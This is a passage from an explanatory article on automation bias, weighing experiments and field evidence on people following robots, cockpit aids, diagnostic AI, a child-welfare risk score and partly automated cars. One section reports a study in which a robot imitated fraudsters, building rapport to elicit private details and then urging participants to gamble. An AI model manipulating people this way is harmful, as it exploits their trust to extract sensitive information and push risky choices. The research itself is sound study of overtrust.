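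In 15 of the study's 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway, compared with 29 of the other 57. Much of this difference may come from the interviews rather than from reckless trust. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question invited helpers to list worries, including any that occurred to them only afterwards. The difference was also not statistically significant.

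Washburn and colleagues ran a related test in a university library in 2022, in which students followed a delivery robot that stopped at an emergency exit. Nobody opened the door for it, even when it waited for a minute. The researchers took this as a sign that people did not overtrust the robot. But the robot had only beeped, and participants were unsure what they were meant to do, so it is hard to count them as refusing a request. One put the package on the floor, remarking that a delivery driver would not open someone's door. When the robot nudged the door instead, all three people who saw it thought it was malfunctioning.

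### Winning trust before misusing it

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid robot called iCub imitate fraudsters, who collect personal details and build rapport before they exploit it. The robot asked participants private questions, then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt. At the end, it encouraged them to gamble the money they had won. Participants tended to disclose sensitive information, follow the robot's suggestions and gamble.

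This robot was not faulty. Its clues had been good, so people had reason to trust it in the hunt, and the mistake would be extending that trust to a bet. In Lee and See's terms, such trust is too coarse. But people may also risk money they have just won in a game more readily than their own savings, and some enjoy a bet whoever suggests it. The disclosures are easier to interpret as a security problem. Someone who wanted to steal personal details could use a friendly robot to ask for them, whether people answered out of trust or politeness.

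### Random advice in a simulated drone war

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested advice on a difficult judgment rather than odd requests. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after drone strikes, and the researchers urged them to treat the task as real.

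In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with the symbol of a civilian ally. One picture then returned without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or ally, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether they had been right.

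The researchers ran the experiment once in a laboratory and once online.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
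| Final answers that were correct, when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The percentages are shares of decisions, not of people, although UC Merced announced that about two-thirds of people had let a robot change their minds. The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, the robot agreed and people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy over all rounds fell less, from 72% to about 63% in the laboratory and from 65% to about 53% online.

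Participants were less willing to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. They were also more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust, and point out that participants might have noticed something wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But this was a weak clue, because even an excellent robot would often have disagreed with them. With two possible answers, a person and a robot disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability *p*, the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). A participant who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree 32% of the time, or in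 about four rounds out of 12, compared with about six for a random robot. The excellent robot would disagree six or more times in roughly one session out of six, so participants could hardly have told the two apart.

The participants had little other information to use. The robot had introduced itself as programmed to process images, and the researchers had presented it as a partner that would help. Online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. Changing the answer is sensible for someone who believes the robot is better at the task. The participants overtrusted the robot by crediting it with an ability it did not have, but an ideal decision-maker with the same information might have made the same mistake.

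The robot had also said that it could be wrong and that the final decision belonged to the participant. This warning did not stop people from following the robot's advice. It is unknown whether the warning made them more careful, because no group received the same advice without it.

Participants' confidence suggests that their trust in the robot was fairly weak. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66% confident in it beforehand, while those who deferred to the robot had been about 50% confident. Deferring barely changed the second group's confidence, which stayed near 48% in the laboratory and rose to 54% online. Many seem to have used the robot to settle what felt like a guess, since people who believed that an expert had just corrected them should have become much surer.

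### Children, adults and people who refuse

If uncertainty explains why people deferred in the drone task, adults should ignore robots when the right answer is obvious. Vollmer and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a classic conformity experiment, in which a person compares the lengths of lines after the other members of a group have all given the same wrong answer. In their version, the other members were three robots.

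Adults did not conform to the robots, but children did to some extent. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* reports that the children were right 87% of the time when alone and 75% of the time with the robots. Digital Trends reports that 74% of the 43 children, aged seven to nine, gave the same wrong answer as the robots. That is hard to reconcile with 75% correct, and the 74% is more likely the share of the children's wrong answers that matched the robots'. Even the children therefore resisted most of the time. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, told Digital Trends that children of this age still suspend disbelief, as they do with toys and puppets.

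The adults' resistance is strong evidence against a general tendency to obey robots. They could see the answer for themselves, and they gave it despite social pressure from three machines. This fits the drone experiments, where people kept their own answers more often when they were more confident, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes do the opposite of what a robot tells them. In *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment on gifts offered by robots and people, 21 people stole cookies from a small humanoid robot and nine touched it without permission. Eight of the nine repeatedly pressed its power button. When the robot told them not to, two quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more until the experimenters stepped in. Nobody stole from or touched the human who took the robot's place.

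### Which experiment can separate the motives?

The drone experiments come closest to isolating trust in competence. The online version used three robots: an expressive humanoid, a machine with a camera that spoke the same lines, and the same machine showing its judgments only in a text box during the task, without reacting to participants' choices. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only machine. Politeness can hardly explain deferring to a machine that doesn't react, so the robots' social behavior seems to have added only a few percentage points. In the laboratory, a life-size robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen.

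Curiosity is an unlikely motive too, because changing an answer revealed nothing new. Participants also could not regard the change as harmless within the story, since a wrong answer could mean killing children. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often, but this link is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants rated the robot after the task, when those who had followed it had a reason to think well of it.

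The drone experiments cannot remove participants' faith in the experimenter. Participants had good reason to assume that researchers would not supply an adviser that answered at random, and much of their belief in its competence may have come from that assumption. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem because people at the residence door did not know that there was an experiment, but curiosity and courtesy could explain what those people did as much as trust could. A compromise is to make the request once participants think the research has finished. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants completed a computer task and were told that the experiment was over. While they waited for their course credits, a robot entered with a tablet and invited them to fill in a voluntary questionnaire of 300 questions, and the researchers counted how many they agreed to answer.

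## Do trained pilots and doctors accept wrong automated advice?

Pilots and doctors often accept wrong automated advice, even when they have the training and information to reject it. Experience protects some of them, but not reliably. Their errors are easier to interpret than those of people who follow a robot through a building or pour juice on a plant at its request, because politeness and curiosity can hardly explain why a pilot shuts down an engine. Some of these studies also measured how well people did without the machine. Most of the studies used simulators or invented cases, so no one could die from a mistake.

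### A simulated cockpit with perfect gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up most fully in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The participants were 80 students, not pilots. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, but they also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge moved into the red or the aircraft passed a point marked on a map.

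Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the gauges and the map were always right. At the end, all 40 still remembered that the gauges were always right. They could have caught every error by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of 100 events, missed 6 and gave a false instruction on the other 6. The table shows how many the average student handled correctly. The researchers published most of these figures, and the rest follow from their totals.

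| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a correct prompt (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events the aid missed (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Events with a false instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 3% of the same events, so the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following 65% of its false instructions. There is no real equivalent for the other group, which received no instructions and so got full marks on the six events where the aid's instructions were false.

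The 3% figure understates the unaided students' errors. On the events the aid missed, the researchers counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing. On the 88 ordinary events, they required the correct response, and unaided students failed to give it 18% of the time. Comparing 41% with 3% is still fair because the researchers applied the same lenient rule to both groups.

The aid helped overall, but automation bias cancelled more than half of its benefit. Its correct prompts helped the average student get about 11 more events right, and its mistakes led the student to get about 6 more wrong, for a net gain of 5.

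The students did not follow the aid blindly either, and checking it helped them slightly. They scored 88.7 on average, while someone who followed every prompt would have scored 88. They corrected 47% of the aid's errors and got about 5.6% of the correctly prompted events wrong, a ratio of about 8.3. As in the earlier example of the careful and suspicious checkers, checking an advisor that is right 88% of the time raises the score only if this ratio is above 7.3.

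On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It detected 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but they put both figures at about 82%. They still obeyed most of its false instructions. On the whole, then, they let the aid replace looking at the gauges, which is automation bias, without overtrusting it. However, they gave their estimates after the flights, so some may have trusted the aid more at first and lowered their opinion of it as they noticed errors.

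Differences between students do fit a link between trust and error. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt they could hand the work over to it made more. (The NASA report describes the first of these results the other way round in places, but its correlations are negative, so it was the more sceptical students who did better.)

### Training and a second pair of eyes

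Airliners have two pilots, who are supposed to check each other as well as the instruments. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by giving the same task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew, and both were responsible for monitoring the gauges. The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Students working in pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. Across both groups, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its false instructions. The study could have failed to detect a small benefit from working in pairs, but not the large one that might be expected if the second student had checked the gauges independently. A parallel simulator study with professional crews also found that automation bias persisted with two people in the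 cockpit.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors, including what causes them and how to prevent them.

| Training | False instructions obeyed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
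| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training made a statistically reliable difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the first. Students who had it still obeyed 43% of the false instructions, and none of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction from the aid had no effect. The study counted only these two kinds of error, so we can't tell whether the trained students also became more likely to ignore correct instructions, which would offset some of the gain.

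The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a false instruction gives a trained person something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses. They can catch a missed event only by watching the gauges the whole time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

### The engine fire that was not there

Students may follow an aid because they don't know the job, so Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional pilots in a study published in 1998. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the engine alerting system gave a false fire warning.

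Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers reminded the pilots during preparation that there were five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down an engine in response to the false alarm. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

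By the standard they gave in their answers, the pilots shut down the engine on too little evidence. Without those answers, the shutdown might look prudent, because an airliner can fly with one engine off, whereas an engine fire that the crew ignores may destroy it. Acting on weak evidence can be the right choice when the stakes are that uneven, but the pilots did not weigh the risks that way.

Some pilots endorsed the rule about checking but broke it without noticing, because they believed they had checked. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and cited them to justify the shutdown, although those indicators had not been present. She calls this "phantom memory".

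It is unclear when the false memories formed. A pilot who expects certain readings to accompany a fire may have misread the panel at the time, in which case making contrary readings more prominent might help. Or the pilot may have acted on the alert alone, without looking at the panel, and filled in the rest later when asked for a reason. Either way, researchers and accident investigators need a record of what the instruments showed, because they can't rely on a pilot's memory of having checked them.

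Mosier suggests that experience can work against pilots here, because they know what a fire should look like and may see what they expect. This is plausible, but the false fire alarm did not test it, because novices did not face the same alarm. Experience did not protect these pilots. A single false alarm also cannot show how much correct alarms would have helped them.

Another study suggests that automation did influence such decisions. Aviation Today, which doesn't name the researchers, reports that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the problem.

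In their 1998 study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested whether accountability makes pilots more careful. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may improve performance, or conscientious pilots may just be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. The lack of effect from the instruction favours the second explanation, although a few sentences from a researcher may not be enough to change how responsible a professional pilot feels.

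In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots responded to conflicting indicators by taking longer, consulting more information and double-checking it. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Pilots feel they have little time in events such as an engine fire.

### Steady automation and poor monitoring

Students in Skitka's experiment missed events because they had stopped watching closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had earlier found that how closely people watch depends on whether the automation's reliability changes over time. In their experiment, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system missed a fault and step in.

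The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some volunteers, while for others its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers with the steady system detected about a third of the faults it missed, and those with the changing system detected about 82%, though both groups had the same access to the gauges. When watching the gauges was their only task, people did it well even with a steady system.

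The last result rules out the simplest explanation, that people can't notice rare faults. The volunteers missed them when other work competed for their attention and nothing about the machine prompted them to look. Their behaviour is also easier to defend, because someone with three jobs and a system that handles most faults in one of them should probably spend more time on the other two. Whether the volunteers monitored too little depends on how much harm each missed fault would do, which a laboratory task can't determine.

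The result is awkward for designers, who want their systems to be as consistent as possible. It also matters for medicine, where a radiologist may read many scans in much the same way with the same software.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

The medical students in the earlier prescribing experiment were beginners using fairly simple software. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with 27 radiologists, some of them very experienced, who believed they were using an AI system.

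The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard label for how suspicious a breast image looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI suggested a category for each. It was right on the first 10 mammograms, which built up its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The radiologists could in principle have caught its errors, because they had the images and were trained to classify them.

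The first two columns of figures show how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The last column combines those rates into an approximate score for the 40 later mammograms, assuming the published rates apply to that set.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
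| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Someone who copied every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong on more than half of these cases. They averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given the spread of scores within each group.

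The last column complicates the usual reading of this study. The inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones, because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only about a fifth to a quarter of the wrong ones. Only the very experienced group did about as well as the system. The less experienced radiologists were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but judged only by how many categories they got right, they did not defer too much. Guo and colleagues treat these as separate faults.

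This doesn't make copying a good policy, because some errors in mammography are more serious than others. A category that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis, while one that is too high can lead to worry and extra tests for healthy women, including needless biopsies. When the supposed AI wrongly suggested a higher category, the inexperienced radiologists moved towards it significantly more than the other two groups did.

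The study also can't establish how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy or how much the right ones raised it, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the same radiologists never classified the images alone. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder, some of the drop from 80% to 20% would have occurred anyway. Difficult images alone can't explain a drop of 60 percentage points, but the true effect of the wrong suggestions could be well below 60.

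The radiologists' introduction to the system was also misleading. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, so a sensible person would expect it to be right most of the time. A system that was right 70% of the time would start that way only about 3% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated and had a high error rate. They measure how radiologists respond when advice they have reason to trust is wrong, not how often software in clinical use misleads them.

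### False alarms on brain scans

A smaller 2025 study included unaided readings, which the mammogram experiment lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. They read each scan twice, once with AI marks and once without. On half the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a small natural widening where one artery branches from another.

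Each of the three groups made 30 readings of these false-alarm scans with the AI and 30 without.

| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with false AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Without the AI, the inexperienced readers recognised the same harmless scans about as often as the experts did, so they could have caught many of these errors. The groups differed in how far the AI's marks swayed them. The experts may have been more confident in their own judgment, or better at explaining away a mark once they looked at it.

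In both imaging studies, inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. The wrong mammogram categories also appear to have swayed experts considerably, but the false aneurysm marks appear not to have swayed them at all, at least by this measure. The aneurysm study had three readers in each group, so it is weak evidence that any group of experts is immune. The tasks also differ. An expert can inspect the one spot marked on an artery and recognise it as a normal variant, but a BI-RADS category is a judgment about a whole examination, so it is harder to find exactly where the machine went wrong.

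### When the explanation exposes the error

Radiologists usually work from images. Doctors on a hospital ward can also use symptoms, test results and physical examinations, so they might notice bad advice more easily. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023.

*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, then saw three predictions from a standard AI model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. A random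 half, 226 people, also saw explanatory images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Healthcare Dive, a health industry news site, reports how each kind of help changed their accuracy.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

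The biased model lowered accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. From these figures, advice without explanations would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one patient in five received a biased prediction. This is a rough estimate, because real models fail in different ways from one built to be biased, and missing a pneumonia may do more harm than a correct diagnosis does good. Still, a model that usually helps can lower a hospital's overall accuracy if it performs badly on one large group of patients.

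The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have made the bias easier to catch. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations openly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that bone density has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia.

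The clinicians may not have known how to read the images. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray doesn't show that the model is relying on bone density, and someone who sees it near the lungs may assume that the model has found something there. The clinicians may also have looked at the prediction and skipped the explanation. A clearer explanation might help if they misread the images, but not if they ignored them. Either way, the study is good evidence that clinicians can fail to use information that ought to discredit the advice. It also measures the harm better than the mammogram experiment, because it included cases that clinicians judged without help.

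It is less clear that the clinicians trusted the model too much, given what they knew. A clinician who is right 73% of the time has good reason to consult a model that may be right more often. The clinicians also saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three ordinary ones, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The explanations were their main warning, and those who did not understand them had almost no other reason to suspect the model.

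### A bias that no single case reveals

Some errors cannbe spotted by looking at a single case. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 online experiment, asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise to decide whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Without advice, neither group treated people differently by race or religion. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

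Clinical expertise did not prevent this. It may have helped little because a recommendation to call the police can look reasonable in any one emergency, and the bias is visible only across many cases. The participants' decisions were fair without the algorithm, which is the best evidence that they could have done better.

The wording of the advice made a large difference. When the algorithm flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending what to do, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. This suggests that the recommendation had replaced their own judgment without changing their beliefs about the person in crisis. It also fits the cockpit experiments, in which people followed the aid's instructions about which button to press. But a flag that had no influence on these participants would presumably have done just as little to correct people who were biased to begin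 with.

### Advice from language models

The software in these experiments produced a label, a mark or a short instruction. A language model can produce a full diagnosis with reasons, and doctors can use it for almost any case. The reasons give doctors more to check, but they can also make the diagnosis more persuasive. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, fluent, assured language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

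Doctors are willing to change their minds on a language model's advice, and doing so can make them much more accurate. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a 2025 trial in which 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and proposed how to manage the case. They then saw recommendations from GPT-4, which much stronger OpenAI models have since replaced, and could revise their answers. The patient was a white man for half of the physicians, whose accuracy rose from 47% to 65%, and a Black woman for the others, whose accuracy rose from 63% to 80%.

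These gains are several times larger than the 2.9 points from the standard model in Jabbour's experiment. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt, since the trial had no group that revised its answers without advice. The physicians also knew that the study was about how AI advice might influence their decisions, which may have encouraged them to change their answers in response to it. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial shows how much doctors gain from a language model's advice but not whether they can recognize when it is wrong.

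*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan. The researchers randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, another model that is now out of date. One group saw the recommendations unchanged, and the other saw them after the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

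Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, provided the errors did not affect how physicians handled the other three. The physicians had the case descriptions and could use ordinary medical references, so they had a reasonable chance of catching the mistakes. They were also free to ignore the model.

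All the physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically, but this did not fully protect them from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, as instruction about automation bias helped Skitka's students, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point gap combines two effects. Physicians who saw an error did not get the correct advice that the others received, and they may also have abandoned a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Only the second effect is harm from following the machine. If correct advice from ChatGPT-4o helped as much as GPT-4's advice seemed to help in the American trial, the lack of correct advice could explain most or even all of the gap. A third group with no AI would separate the two effects.

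## Does overtrust appear in real use, outside experiments?

Overtrust appears in real use, most clearly among drivers who supervise cars that steer themselves, though staff at a child-welfare hotline often overrode a risk score when it was wrong. Field evidence avoids one objection to laboratory work, that people follow the machine to please the researcher. But unlike in the study of the robot at the Harvard student residences, researchers rarely control when a system in real use fails, and they often can't tell what people would have done without the system.

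### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's past welfare involvement and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

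The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had been returning zeros by mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen, for 11,802 calls in which workers had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

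Workers treated calls with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the tool blindly. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher recalculated score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and for 15% of the others.

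Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between correct and mistaken flags is somewhat wider than nine points, but still modest. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that workers corrected overestimates.

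Not all of the 57% are commission errors, though, because a call can warrant investigation even if its recalculated score is below the threshold. Workers investigated about 45% of all calls, and a call with a recalculated score of 16 might well have justified a visit. Overriding a correct flag isn't always a mistake either, because the score measures only risk, and workers also have to consider what the caller said and whether someone has recently investigated the family.

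The results also don't show that workers noticed the errors. Someone who ignored the score and decided from the call and the case file would have produced much the same pattern. The tool did change what workers did, since they investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned a mandatory flag before it was introduced and 71% afterwards. Yet they investigated these high-risk calls about equally often whether the displayed score was high or much too low, which is puzzling if the score itself caused the increase. The tool may have led workers to look harder at the records behind it, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

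Either way, trained staff handling real cases did not let a wrong score replace their own judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this may be because workers could still open the county's records, which held the correct data, had learned the job before the tool existed, and had the authority to contradict the tool. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not vary the conditions to test them.

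### Two crashes with hands-free driving

A partly automated (Level 2) car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the car misses something. The driver may have only a few seconds to correct a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has repeatedly found that drivers rely too much on partial driving automation. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In the first, in San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's sensors recorded where its driver was looking.

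| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car warned the driver to look at the road |
| About 12 seconds | The stopped Honda came into clear view |
| 8 seconds | The car warned the driver again |
| Last 5 seconds | The driver looked mostly at the navigation screen |
| 0.2 seconds | The driver's last glance at the road began |

The car gave each warning only after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds without a break. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of 0.4 seconds according to one part of the report and about one second according to another. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds because even a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer.

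The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he showed Ford's representatives that he understood the system, so he probably knew that he was supposed to watch the road. He also had enough time to react, and another driver had swerved around the same Honda shortly before.

This is strong evidence that he relied on the car when he should not have. The evidence that he trusted it is weaker, because the NTSB never interviewed him and people also look at navigation screens in cars that can't steer themselves. But he looked away for five seconds or more twice within half a minute, and at that speed he would have found it hard to stay in his lane without automation. It is reasonable to conclude that he expected the car to drive safely while he looked away.

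The second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, is a much less clear example. The driver was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when her Ford hit two stopped vehicles and killed their drivers. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone. The NTSB listed overreliance among the causes, but alcohol, speed and a phone could have caused this crash in an ordinary car.

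Drivers' own accounts can't settle whether overtrust appears in real use. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, describes a driver in Katy, Texas, whose Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. He told police that the self-driving software had been on. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reports that preliminary data from the car showed he had switched the system on and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Without those data, investigators might have counted the crash as a case of overtrust.

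### How ordinary drivers pay attention

Crash investigations can't show how drivers behave when they don't crash. Studies of attention during ordinary driving suggest that the San Antonio driver's inattention was an extreme form of a common behavior.

Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month and filmed them on ordinary roads. The results, published in 2021, showed that people whose car kept itself in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, but the volunteers knew they were being filmed, which probably made them more careful. This fits the earlier cockpit finding that people monitor a steady system poorly.

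Drivers supervising an automated car can crash even while watching the road. In three test-track experiments published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object with their eyes on it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes.

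Distraction can't explain these collisions, because the drivers saw the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it. That makes the collisions better evidence of overtrust than most real crashes. But the drivers were on a test track, where some may have assumed that the researchers would not let them get hurt. Driving over a garbage bag is also fairly sensible, even for a driver who doesn't trust the car to avoid it.

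Some missed hazards have little to do with automation. In laboratory research cited by the NTSB, people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, participants drove without automation and sometimes looked at a display inside the car. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often than after shorter glances. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. A driver can therefore miss a stopped car because stopped cars are rare or because of a badly timed glance, regardless of how much they trust the automation.

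### Why crash reports do not give a rate of overtrust

US regulators have opened several investigations into driver assistance since 2025. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. The agency had records of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries in all. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports on another investigation, into driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Cars using it had hit stopped vehicles in five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in federal records where one of Tesla's systems was reported as engaged.

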